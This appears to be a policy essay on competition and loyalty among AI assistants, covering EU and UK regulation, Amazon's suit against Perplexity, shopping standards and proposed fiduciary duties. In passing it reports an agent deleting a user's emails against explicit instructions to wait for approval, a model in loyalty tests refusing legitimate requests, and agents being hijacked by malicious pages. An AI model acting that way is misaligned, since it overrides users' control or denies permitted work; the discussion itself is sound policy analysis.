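Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp, the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. The companies behind these assistants used the same interface that a travel agency uses to message its customers. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from that interface, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI. It let rivals back in for a fee in March and offered them one free month in May, according to Hancock, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

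On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms, including free access. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law. An interim order requires only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition. Even so, this was only the Commission's second interim order under the procedure in place since 2003.

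The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and disobeying it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal. It objects that European companies paying for WhatsApp's business service would be subsidising OpenAI and other giants, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

That is a reasonable complaint about ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users of its own, but a much weaker one about Luzia or Poke, which have no comparable way of reaching people. A fee that covered only Meta's costs might have dealt with both problems, but someone would have had to work out those costs. Ribera said the fee Meta proposed was unsustainable for competitors but gave no details. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision also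 rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban.

Meta AI still has an advantage under the order because it appears in WhatsApp's search bar and users can't remove it. A rival with free access gets a chat that users have to find and open themselves. Italy's competition authority has been investigating Meta AI's placement since July 2025.

Android is a harder case because an assistant on a phone can do much more than exchange messages. Google's Gemini has full access to functions that rivals can use only in part, such as waking to a spoken command or operating other apps. On 16 July, the European Commission ordered Google under the DMA to open these functions to rivals. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an assistant other than Gemini to book a taxi. About 60% of users in the EU have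 an Android device.

The Commission expects users to benefit from July 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a critical analysis of the decision, gives August 2027 as the main deadline and August 2028 as the deadline for always-on voice commands.

According to the same analysis, the final decision kept 12 of the 13 features in the April draft but added that a rival may need a certificate from Google, or from a body that Google approves, before it can use five of them. These five include reading the data that apps store on the phone and operating apps through the screen, so they cover most of what makes an agent useful. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

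In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from access. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission may now consider agents riskier than the connected devices in that case. They probably are, because an agent that reads the screen and presses buttons in any app could send money to a thief if a malicious web page misled it. This risk justifies screening assistants, but Google has a conflict of interest when it screens Gemini's competitors. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the Android measures well targeted, but it assessed the April draft.

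A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines from January 2027, and chatbots that search the web are eligible to receive it. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported Google's appeal on 29 September. Google is challenging both decisions at the EU's General Court because it believes they would weaken privacy and security, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

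### Choice screens and the power of defaults

The UK may give assistants a place on the screen where people choose a search engine. Under a plan from the CMA, the competition regulator, anyone setting up a new Android device or installing Chrome would have to make a choice before continuing. Existing Chrome users would get the screen with a major update. After that, users would see a yearly reminder that they could skip.

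An assistant would qualify if it met criteria for general search, technical quality and security, but the CMA hasn't confirmed that any does. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) summarises the replies that the CMA published on 26 October:

- Google argues that assistants fall outside the search activity that the CMA has power to regulate. It also thinks they could push rival search engines off the screen and reduce visits to publishers' websites.
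- OpenAI wants assistants to qualify, but objects that Google would assess the applications of its own competitors. It asks for clearer rules and prompt oversight by the CMA.
- DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, objects to the way the CMA would allocate places.

Google's point about publishers is plausible, though its own AI Overviews have the same effect. DuckDuckGo objects to how the screen would allocate places. If more than 12 providers qualify, the five most popular always appear and the rest draw lots for the other seven places. With 20 qualifying providers, each of the 15 outside the top five would appear on only 7/15, or about 47%, of screens. For the first six months, the CMA would measure popularity by downloads from Google's app store, which would favour an app like ChatGPT that people download for many reasons besides search. DuckDuckGo says its selection rate in France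 tripled once it reached the top five.

The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026. The best evidence on search engines suggests that the choice screen alone would change little. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with American desktop users and found that making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But 33% of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks preferred to keep it. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many people didn't switch back.

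Most people chose Google when asked, but quite a few of them liked the alternative once they had used it. A free month with a rival AI assistant might therefore persuade more people to switch than listing it on a choice screen. The results may not carry over exactly to assistants. ChatGPT is already better known than most of Google's search rivals, which should help it on a choice screen. Leaving an assistant is also harder than leaving a search engine, because the assistant remembers more about the user.

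Defaults also influence how people invest their savings. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) cites research on automated investment services, known as robo-advisers. Investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the service's default of 50% shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. People will probably also accept defaults for smaller decisions, such as hotel bookings.

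### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

Shops may refuse to deal with the assistant a user has chosen. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human shopper to get past Amazon's defences.

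In March 2026, a federal judge barred the agent from Amazon while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on the Power Ventures case, in which the courts held that Facebook members' permission wasn't enough to let Power Ventures keep using their accounts, as it had done, after Facebook told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August because of how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions for navigating the site, according to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides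 Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice".

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), calling the agent "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, so the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

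The argument for Perplexity is that people who are allowed to shop on Amazon should be allowed to choose their tools. Few people would accuse the maker of a blind customer's screen reader of hacking. Perplexity also argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival whose agent undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon has that motive, since advertisers gain nothing from a banner that no person sees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

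Amazon's argument about security is stronger. A customer's account contains addresses, past orders and payment details, and the agent sends screenshots of those pages to a company that Amazon didn't choose and can't inspect. If a malicious product page hijacked the agent, Amazon would probably have to deal with the disputed order. An agent that poses as a person also makes it harder for Amazon to recognise a thief using the customer's password.

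Agents could answer many of shops' objections by identifying themselves, but shops could then block them more easily. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and let shops exclude them only for specific security reasons would protect both sides better than anti-hacking law does. Someone would have to judge whether those reasons were valid, and a shop that earns money from advertising would have an incentive to claim them often.

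The ruling is also narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the court decided a new question on the facts before it. Comet works through a browser on the user's computer, but Meta's Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, so it probably contacts shops from a server. A court could decide that Meta, rather than the user, is gaining access. The ruling also does not require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still block them by technical means, as it did with Muse.

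### Who writes the standards

Shops that accept agents usually connect to them through shared standards, so the companies that write these standards influence who can take part. Google developed its shopping protocol, UCP, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. OpenAI launched another protocol, ACP, with the payments company Stripe. Both groups published their specifications for anyone to use.

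A shop that adopts UCP publishes a file on its own website listing what an agent can do there, and any agent can read it. With ACP, the shop instead sends its product catalogue to the assistant's provider. UCP is more open in principle, because a new assistant can discover a shop without first arranging to receive its catalogue.

In practice, the difference may be small, because neither protocol gives a shop the right to appear in an answer. A hotel in Lyon could follow UCP and still be missing from Google's AI Mode, because Google sets the conditions for its own products. The Autorité de la concurrence also worries about new companies having to comply with standards they had no part in writing.

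MCP has a more formal structure. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But a board of paying members controls the foundation's budget, strategic investments and membership criteria. The board's members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User groups have no formal role, and someone harmed by a technical decision has no right to challenge it.

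Gamba and colleagues conclude that membership tier decides outcomes. Their evidence shows that paying members control the money and the admission of members, but it is weaker on who decides technical proposals. Who decides them still matters because the proposal to build ad labels into MCP, for instance, would go through a foundation whose board includes several companies that sell advertising. A stronger commitment to users is possible. The board that oversees the internet's technical standards tells the people who write them to favour end users when interests conflict.

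### What happened to earlier tools that worked for users

Gamba and colleagues compare four older kinds of software that, like agents, promised to act for their users.

| Tool | Who could influence it early on | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ad blockers | Volunteers kept public lists of what to block, which anyone could copy and change | Google restricted how Chrome extensions could use the lists |
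| Recommender systems | Only the platforms, which held the data and set the goals from the start | EU law now requires some user choice, but audits found little change |
| Robo-advisers | Financial regulators, who already had rules on advice | The rules survived, but firms kept a lot of freedom in questionnaires and defaults |
| Spam filters | Volunteers ran blocklists with fairly open criteria | Big email providers took over with private filters |

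Ad blockers are the closest parallel to the Android dispute. Chrome originally let an extension inspect each request a web page made and cancel those that fetched ads. In 2019, Google announced a new design in which extensions submit a limited number of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Google didn't ban any ad blocker. It gave security and speed as its reasons, and both had some basis. Malicious extensions had the same powers as ad blockers, and about 90% of the blocking rules in the main public list went unused in typical browsing.

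Developers disagree about how much blocking power Chrome users lost. Firefox kept the old design, so uBlock Origin still works there in full, but a Chrome user who wants the full version has to change browsers. Google could similarly keep a rival assistant's access to Android nominally intact while redesigning what that access allows. *Keeping the Gate* notes that the Commission's final text replaced several references to specific programming interfaces with broader descriptions of results. Outsiders can easily test whether a documented interface works, but proving that Google hasn't achieved a result is harder.

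The history of robo-advisers suggests that companies can also comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. European law requires robo-advisers to assess how much risk each client can bear. Audits found that some of the questions they asked did not affect the result, and that two firms could give a client the same risk label but substantially different portfolios. Google could similarly undermine certification on Android by publishing fair criteria and then taking months to process each application.

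Spam filters complicate the case against central control. People now get far less spam, partly because large providers can learn from huge amounts of mail. But small senders often can't find out why their messages disappear, and the volunteers who once argued about the criteria in public have lost most of their influence. Gamba and colleagues admit that the history doesn't show whether better filters required that loss. Most people would probably accept the trade for email. The trade would be worse for an assistant, because users notice spam in their inbox but not a hotel missing from a recommendation.

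They derive three conditions from these cases for outsiders to keep such tools open to challenge: outsiders can observe what the tool does without the company's cooperation, run alternatives on infrastructure the company doesn't control, and formally contest the tool's decisions. Assistants do poorly on the first condition because only the provider can read the records of what an agent did. They do better on the second because anyone can run their own MCP software, but most people use agents whose providers decide which servers those agents may call. The conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a prediction, because only four cases, all American or European, serve as both their source and their evidence.

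### Acting too early or too late

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned the French authority that early regulation could discourage experiments that would have produced better products, if regulators misjudge where the technology is going. It argued that building an assistant into existing products can improve them and save users effort. For example, Gemini can look up a hotel's address in Google Maps without the user having to connect the two. ICLE also thinks these markets may stay competitive, because investors continue to fund new AI companies and because a person gains little from other people using the same assistant, unlike with a messaging app.

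Apple announced in June that it wouldn't launch its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the DMA, according to CNN's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). Users there are already going without it, though it's debatable how much the law is to blame, since withholding a popular product also puts pressure on the Commission.

ICLE's warning applies better to Android than to WhatsApp. To reopen WhatsApp, Meta only had to restore terms it had offered until the previous autumn. If the Commission turns out to be wrong, Meta will have lost some fees and borne some extra costs, but waiting years for a final decision might have forced small assistants that depended on WhatsApp to close. Google has to build new ways into Android, and a mistake could expose people's messages or bank accounts, so a deadline a year away makes more sense there.

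New investment shows that companies can build assistants, but most users remain with three providers, and a newcomer without its own phone or messaging app has to spend heavily to reach them. The Autorité similarly finds that entering the market is easier than growing in it. One reason is the cost of running the models, which increases with every task an agent performs.

The Autorité's opinion, issued the day after the Android decision, takes a cautious middle position. It makes six recommendations:

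1. Authorities should fully apply the laws they have, try non-binding guidance before new rules, and leave any new legislation to the EU.
2. Competition authorities should watch large companies' investments in rival developers, whether people can really use an assistant other than the default, and how agents select and rank services.
3. Developers should have fair access to the channels through which they distribute agents, especially cloud marketplaces for AI models, which the Commission should consider covering under the DMA.
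4. Public bodies should help users compare assistants by educating them, enforcing consumer law and testing agents technically.
5. Companies should let other developers' agents work with their services and let users move their data between agents.
6. Companies should develop shopping standards openly, so that no dominant company can control them.

The last two would do the most to make switching easier, but they are requests to companies, some of which profit when it is hard. The WhatsApp case suggests that requests may not be enough, since Meta restricted an interface that had been open to rivals.

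Under the fifth, the Autorité also wants people to be able to switch without losing much information or functionality, which requires more than a download button. Old chats and stated preferences are easy to put in a file, but an agent's connections to other accounts are harder to transfer because each company involved has to authorise the new agent. The assistant may also have drawn conclusions about the user that no one has recorded in a form another company's model could use.

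A portability rule could require the provider to export the assistant's conclusions about the user in plain language. The user could then read them before switching and might learn, for example, why the assistant kept rejecting hotels without a gym. The file would also be very useful to a thief, so the provider would need to confirm the user's identity before releasing it, without making the check so tedious that users give up on switching.

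## Duties of loyalty and agents independent of platforms

Being able to switch assistants helps users only if at least one available assistant acts in their interest. A duty of loyalty would legally require providers to act in the user's interest. Some researchers would rather build agents run by companies that sell nothing else, so that there is little conflict of interest.

### What a human agent owes a client

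When a traveller hires a person to book the hotel in Lyon, the law calls the relationship agency. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* quotes the Restatement, a standard summary of American law, under which agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other accepts. This makes the agent a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first. The agent has to follow instructions, take reasonable care and tell the client anything that matters to the booking. Loyalty also means avoiding conflicts of interest, unless the client knows about them and agrees.

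Someone can breach the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares using information from a client. By the same logic, the human booking agent couldn't secretly keep a hotel's commission even if that hotel was the best in Lyon.

Duties of loyalty do not automatically bind an AI agent. In the UK, only people and entities such as companies can be agents in law, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law*. Courts treat software as a tool of whoever uses it, and software has no money to pay damages.

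The provider is a company, so it could owe the duty of loyalty instead. But Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges would impose the duty without new legislation, because agency law requires the client to control what the agent does. A user who types "book me a hotel" controls the task but does not control OpenAI.

Marks sees more room to apply existing fiduciary doctrine in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. The features that matter in fiduciary law are a defined purpose, real delegation and a client whose trust makes them vulnerable. Social networks lacked these features, but companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, which encourages that trust. If Marks is right, a provider that advertises an agent to negotiate for users would be more exposed to fiduciary claims than one that advertises a search box.

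Product liability doesn't substitute for a duty of loyalty. As ZwillGen points out, a product can be safe and work as its maker intended while still favoring the maker's profit over the user's interests. For example, an agent that books a slightly overpriced hotel room isn't defective if the room is real and clean.

### Suing over an assistant in England and Wales

In December 2025, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO published an analysis of how the law of England and Wales would treat four imaginary assistants. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes them: a wellbeing chatbot that misses a user's worsening mental health, an assistant that manages purchases and investments against its user's interests, a legal tool that gives bad advice on housing or benefits, and a companion that gradually makes its user's politics more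 intolerant. The analysis found significant gaps in legal protection in all four cases.

In the second case, which is close to the Lyon booking, a British traveller suspects that the assistant chose a hotel for its commission. The UK has no law specifically about AI, so the traveller has to rely on general consumer and data protection law. A data request would reveal in general terms how the provider processes personal data, but not why the assistant picked this hotel. For some claims, the traveller would also have to show that the provider fell below a standard of care, which nobody has yet defined for assistants. The provider could also reply that the traveller should have checked other sites, although people use assistants mainly to avoid doing that.

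Stronger rules often apply only above a threshold. For example, an assistant for "wellbeing" probably isn't a medical device, because its maker doesn't claim a medical purpose. According to Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, the institute planned to develop recommendations with others over the following months.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, was more confident in August 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the group's final statement sets out its expectation that existing contract and tort law will govern most harms from AI and be flexible enough for new problems. Both views could be right, because English law may well have an answer for a traveller who overpaid by £15, but finding out would cost far more than that.

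### Proposals for a legal duty

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, wants agents to have a duty of loyalty. Its *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of someone asking for the best dishwasher for their needs and budget. A loyal agent compares price, efficiency and reliability by the buyer's criteria, while a disloyal one might favour manufacturers that pay it. The organisation's *Building Consumer Agency* argues that trust will need technical and design guarantees as well as legal ones. It also imagines a "personal consumer advocate" that looks for patterns across many customers and organises those customers. This could help provide evidence of steering, which can be visible across a thousand bookings but not in a single one.

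Genasci Smith and colleagues turn the idea into four obligations for the companies that develop or deploy an agent:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
2. Don't steer users towards your own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the task only for the task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

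The duty of loyalty would cover only what the user had delegated. It would apply first in healthcare and finance, where professionals already have such duties, so it might not cover the Lyon traveller at first.

A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would cover ordinary shopping and travel sooner. It would require large platforms to admit agents that their users authorise, and would require those agents' providers to register with the FTC and accept duties to users. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 21 July 2026 as one of several AI bills (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

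The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, sets out those duties. An agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with ordinary care and keep records of its actions. It may not sell the user's data or use it for advertising or profiling. No contract or click on "I agree" can waive any of these duties.

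| | Human agent | Genasci Smith and colleagues | June draft of the AI AGENT Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes the duty | The agent | The agent's developer and deployer | The agent, with its provider responsible for reasonable safeguards |
| Commission from a hotel | Only if the client knows and agrees | Disclose it, and don't let it materially harm the user | No explicit ban unless the user loses by it |
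| Other uses of the client's data | Only with consent | Only with informed consent | No commercial use, even with consent |
| Main enforcer | The client, in court | Regulators, with private lawsuits as a supplement | The FTC |

The draft forbids actions that benefit "the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, although software doesn't earn commissions. A court would probably read the term to include the provider, but it would be harder to read it to include a sponsor. If a sponsor gained, the traveller might have to rely on the clause about reasonable expectations.

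The duties also apply only to agents that users authorise to deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers. An assistant that only recommends hotels might owe its user none of these duties, although the bookshop experiment showed how strongly recommendations alone can steer people. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. The bill also doesn't settle who pays if someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than they expected.

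Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that the prerequisites for the scheme don't exist yet. The draft assigns most of the work of creating them to the FTC and the US standards agency, NIST. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it wouldn't require providers to adopt NIST's standard for verifying agents, and they would make adoption a condition of registration.

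### Agents that no platform controls

A duty of loyalty does not remove a provider's incentive to break it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want to remove that incentive. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, which deals with both sides. Amazon and Google are go-betweens that also serve their own interests and largely decide what buyers and sellers can do. A "platform agent" would take on this role, while an "agent advocate" would represent only its user and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

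Shahidi and colleagues make a similar distinction. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes it as a choice between "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop lends to its customers, and "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from shop to shop. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is a bowling-shoe agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that Amazon doesn't tell users how it weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

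With an advocate, the Lyon booking might start with a message to several hotels' agents rather than a search on one booking site. The advocate would still need a directory to find the hotels, but it could compare several directories and stop using one that kept hiding good rooms. Kapoor and colleagues think this requires three kinds of support.

Small companies could build independent agents on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but either supplier might change its strategy. Models that anyone can download are safer to build on, though their licences may forbid uses that take revenue from the developer, and Chinese models have to follow the Communist Party's rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models and make computing power affordable.

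Under open standards, each agent would carry a credential showing what it can do, who is responsible for it, and perhaps that it has accepted a fiduciary duty. Common protocols would let agents from different companies communicate. Clearinghouses between them would detect fraud, collusion and prompt injection, and give users a way to seek redress.

**Market regulation.** Regulators would stop platforms from shutting advocates out, and make sure users could take their data to another provider.

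A clearinghouse that handled every booking could itself become a gatekeeper. Kapoor and colleagues reply that platforms are powerful because they bundle many functions, and a clearinghouse would have only one. But they model clearinghouses partly on payment networks, which also have a narrow function and can still charge merchants substantial fees. The DNS fault at Amazon Web Services also showed how much damage a component with one function can do when it fails. Several competing clearinghouses would be better, if they could agree on common rules.

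Kapoor and colleagues also concede that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, and that a company might start with a loyal agent and later turn it into a platform agent. They think agents are more likely to succeed because an agent can combine feeds or messages from several networks, so its user doesn't have to persuade friends to move. This helps on social media but matters less for hotels, where a traveller doesn't need friends on the same booking site.

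The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, proposed combining duties of loyalty with changes to the market in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (June 2026). It called for fiduciary duties for AI agents that do the work of human agents, mandatory audits, interoperability, and a ban on dominant companies using infrastructure or distribution to shut out rivals. It also called for consumers to get the kind of data protection that business customers already have.

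The institute returned to the subject of market power in November with *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. Colville warns that if one or a few companies dominate, they could charge merchants excessive commissions, use personal data to set prices and use people's dependence on agents for political coercion. Competition works best against abuses that users notice, such as high fees, so a duty of loyalty would add more protection against those they don't notice, such as the omission of a hotel from a list.

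### What providers have promised

Some providers have made their own promises about advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI published advertising principles for ChatGPT, including a promise that ads would not influence answers. In February, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads. Perplexity experimented with ads but later moved away from them.

OpenAI began testing ads weeks later and has since expanded them. The audits so far are consistent with its promise, but no outsider has tested whether the underlying model favours advertisers.

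A promise about ads also covers only part of loyalty. An assistant without ads could still take a commission on each booking or favour its provider's own services. This gap mattered less when Claude mainly answered questions, but Anthropic has since released Duet, which acts for users. Under a stronger pledge, neither payments from sellers nor the provider's own interests would affect which options the agent finds, how it describes them or which it buys. The duties in Warner's draft, if enacted, would still bind a company that withdrew such a pledge.

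### Who pays for a loyal agent

Steering can cost users more than it earns the provider. Suppose an assistant steers ten purchases a year, each time costing the user $15 and earning the provider an extra $5. The user loses $150 a year and the provider gains $50. If the user instead paid the provider $60 a year for a loyal assistant, both would be better off.

But a disloyal provider could charge the same $60, keep steering and make $110. Users who can't tell a loyal provider from a disloyal one have little reason to pay for loyalty. Few people in the experiments noticed concealed persuasion, which casts doubt on Consumer Reports' expectation that companies will have to prove their loyalty because nobody will trust an agent that lacks it. A legal duty with serious audits would therefore also help honest companies by making their promise of loyalty believable.

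Loyal agents would also compete with free ones that shops provide because they increase sales. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart's chief executive said shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. (People who open Sparky may have planned to buy more anyway.)

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Warner's draft explicitly allows agents to charge users. But its ban on using users' data for advertising would probably cover even ads chosen to match the current request, as ChatGPT's are. Users couldn't waive the ban, even if they would happily accept such ads in return for a free agent.

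This could leave poorer people without an agent, or with one that the law doesn't cover because it only gives advice. Public computing power would help, but taxpayers would have to fund it. Another option is a fixed commission in euros, the same for every paying hotel, rather than a percentage of the price. The agent would then gain nothing by choosing one paying hotel over another, but it would still have a reason to ignore hotels that paid nothing and to encourage people to travel.

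Websites funded by advertising would also need another source of income if agents replaced their human readers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an advocate could inspect an article, decide whether it is worth a small payment, and provably forget it if not.

### Proving disloyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, because users can't see the steering and each loses little. A regulator can add up the losses, which would total €30 million if an assistant cost two million travellers €15 each. Warner's draft would require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine.

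The records the draft requires may have the same gap as Muse's audit trail. An agent must record "actions taken on the user's behalf", which might not include the hotels it rejected. A better rule would also cover rejected options and any commercial instructions in force.

An outright ban on secret commissions is much easier to enforce than a ban on only those that harm the user. Under an outright ban, evidence of the payment is enough. Under the narrower ban, someone has to show that the user would have been better off with another option, such as a different hotel, and the parties can dispute that over details like breakfast and street noise. An honest provider can comply with the outright ban by disclosing the payment or refusing it.

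An agent can also fail its user without being disloyal. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from a Meta researcher's inbox, although the researcher had told it to recommend deletions and wait for approval. Nobody profited, so this was a failure of obedience and care. To detect disloyalty, a regulator could compare the agent's behavior with and without the commercial arrangement, as described earlier.

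Standard tests of agent loyalty are at an early stage. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes a framework for testing "observable contractual loyalty". The Loyal Agents results come from 47 scenarios and are not presented as broad validation. Even an agent that passed all 47 could fail up to about 6% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence limit. In tests of whether an agent would honour the spirit of fiduciary duty, the model sometimes refused legitimate requests because of doubts about its authority. A law that punished disloyalty but not unhelpfulness might encourage more such refusals.

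Companies may object that nobody can guarantee how a complex model behaves. Owens and Law answer that this would be an argument against releasing the agent. Their answer is a good one for commissions, because a provider knows whether it has signed a deal with a hotel chain. It is too harsh for flaws such as a tendency to favor the first item in a list, since an agent with that flaw may still choose better than its user would. For such flaws, the draft's requirement of reasonable safeguards is more sensible than a demand for perfect loyalty.

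### When the user's wishes harm others

A human agent's duty of loyalty doesn't permit fraud on a client's behalf, and Consumer Reports says an AI agent must not act illegally either. Warner's draft lets platforms exclude agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud.

Legal but antisocial requests are harder. A traveller might want the agent to reserve six refundable rooms in Lyon and cancel five on the last day. This helps the traveller but hurts the hotels and anyone else who needed a room. If every agent did it, hotels would stop offering free cancellation. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates won't solve problems like this, and suggest using clearinghouses to monitor harm to others. Hotels could also limit the number of open reservations per person, so the agent could be loyal within the rules.

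One provider may also serve both sides. Owens and Law give the example of an estate agent, who can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. If one company provided both the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent, it would have access to the most the traveller would pay and the least the hotel would accept. It would at least need to keep the two sets of data apart and tell each side that it also serves the other.

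A user's instructions can also conflict with their own interests. Warner's draft forbids both ignoring directions and causing foreseeable harm, and a request for a payday loan can bring those two rules into conflict. A sensible agent would show the total cost and any cheaper alternatives, then let the user decide.

### Independent agents on borrowed models

An agent can be independent of shops and booking sites and still depend on a large provider's model. Anthropic, for example, cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. This dependence can also affect loyalty, because if the model learned in training to prefer famous hotel chains, the agent will too, and its maker may not know. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, stresses that an agent's behaviour is shaped by the companies that train, host and develop it, and by its users. This makes it hard to decide who was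 disloyal when an agent makes a bad booking.

Kolt (2026) treats delegation, like loyalty, as an old problem of agency. Warner's draft would let an agent transfer its authority to another company's AI only with the user's specific permission, and the other AI would then have the same duties. It isn't clear whether sending the user's request to Claude or GPT counts as a transfer. If it does, the model's supplier would have to be loyal to the customers of every small company that used the model, and might refuse to supply those companies. Otherwise, the small company would be responsible for a model it can't inspect.

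Kapoor and colleagues respond by proposing open models, but in 2025 they expected that users would be unable to run a capable advocate on their own devices for some time. That still seems true for difficult shopping tasks, so an independent agent would probably need a bigger open model on rented computers. Its maker could at least switch cloud companies, while Windsurf could not take Claude elsewhere.
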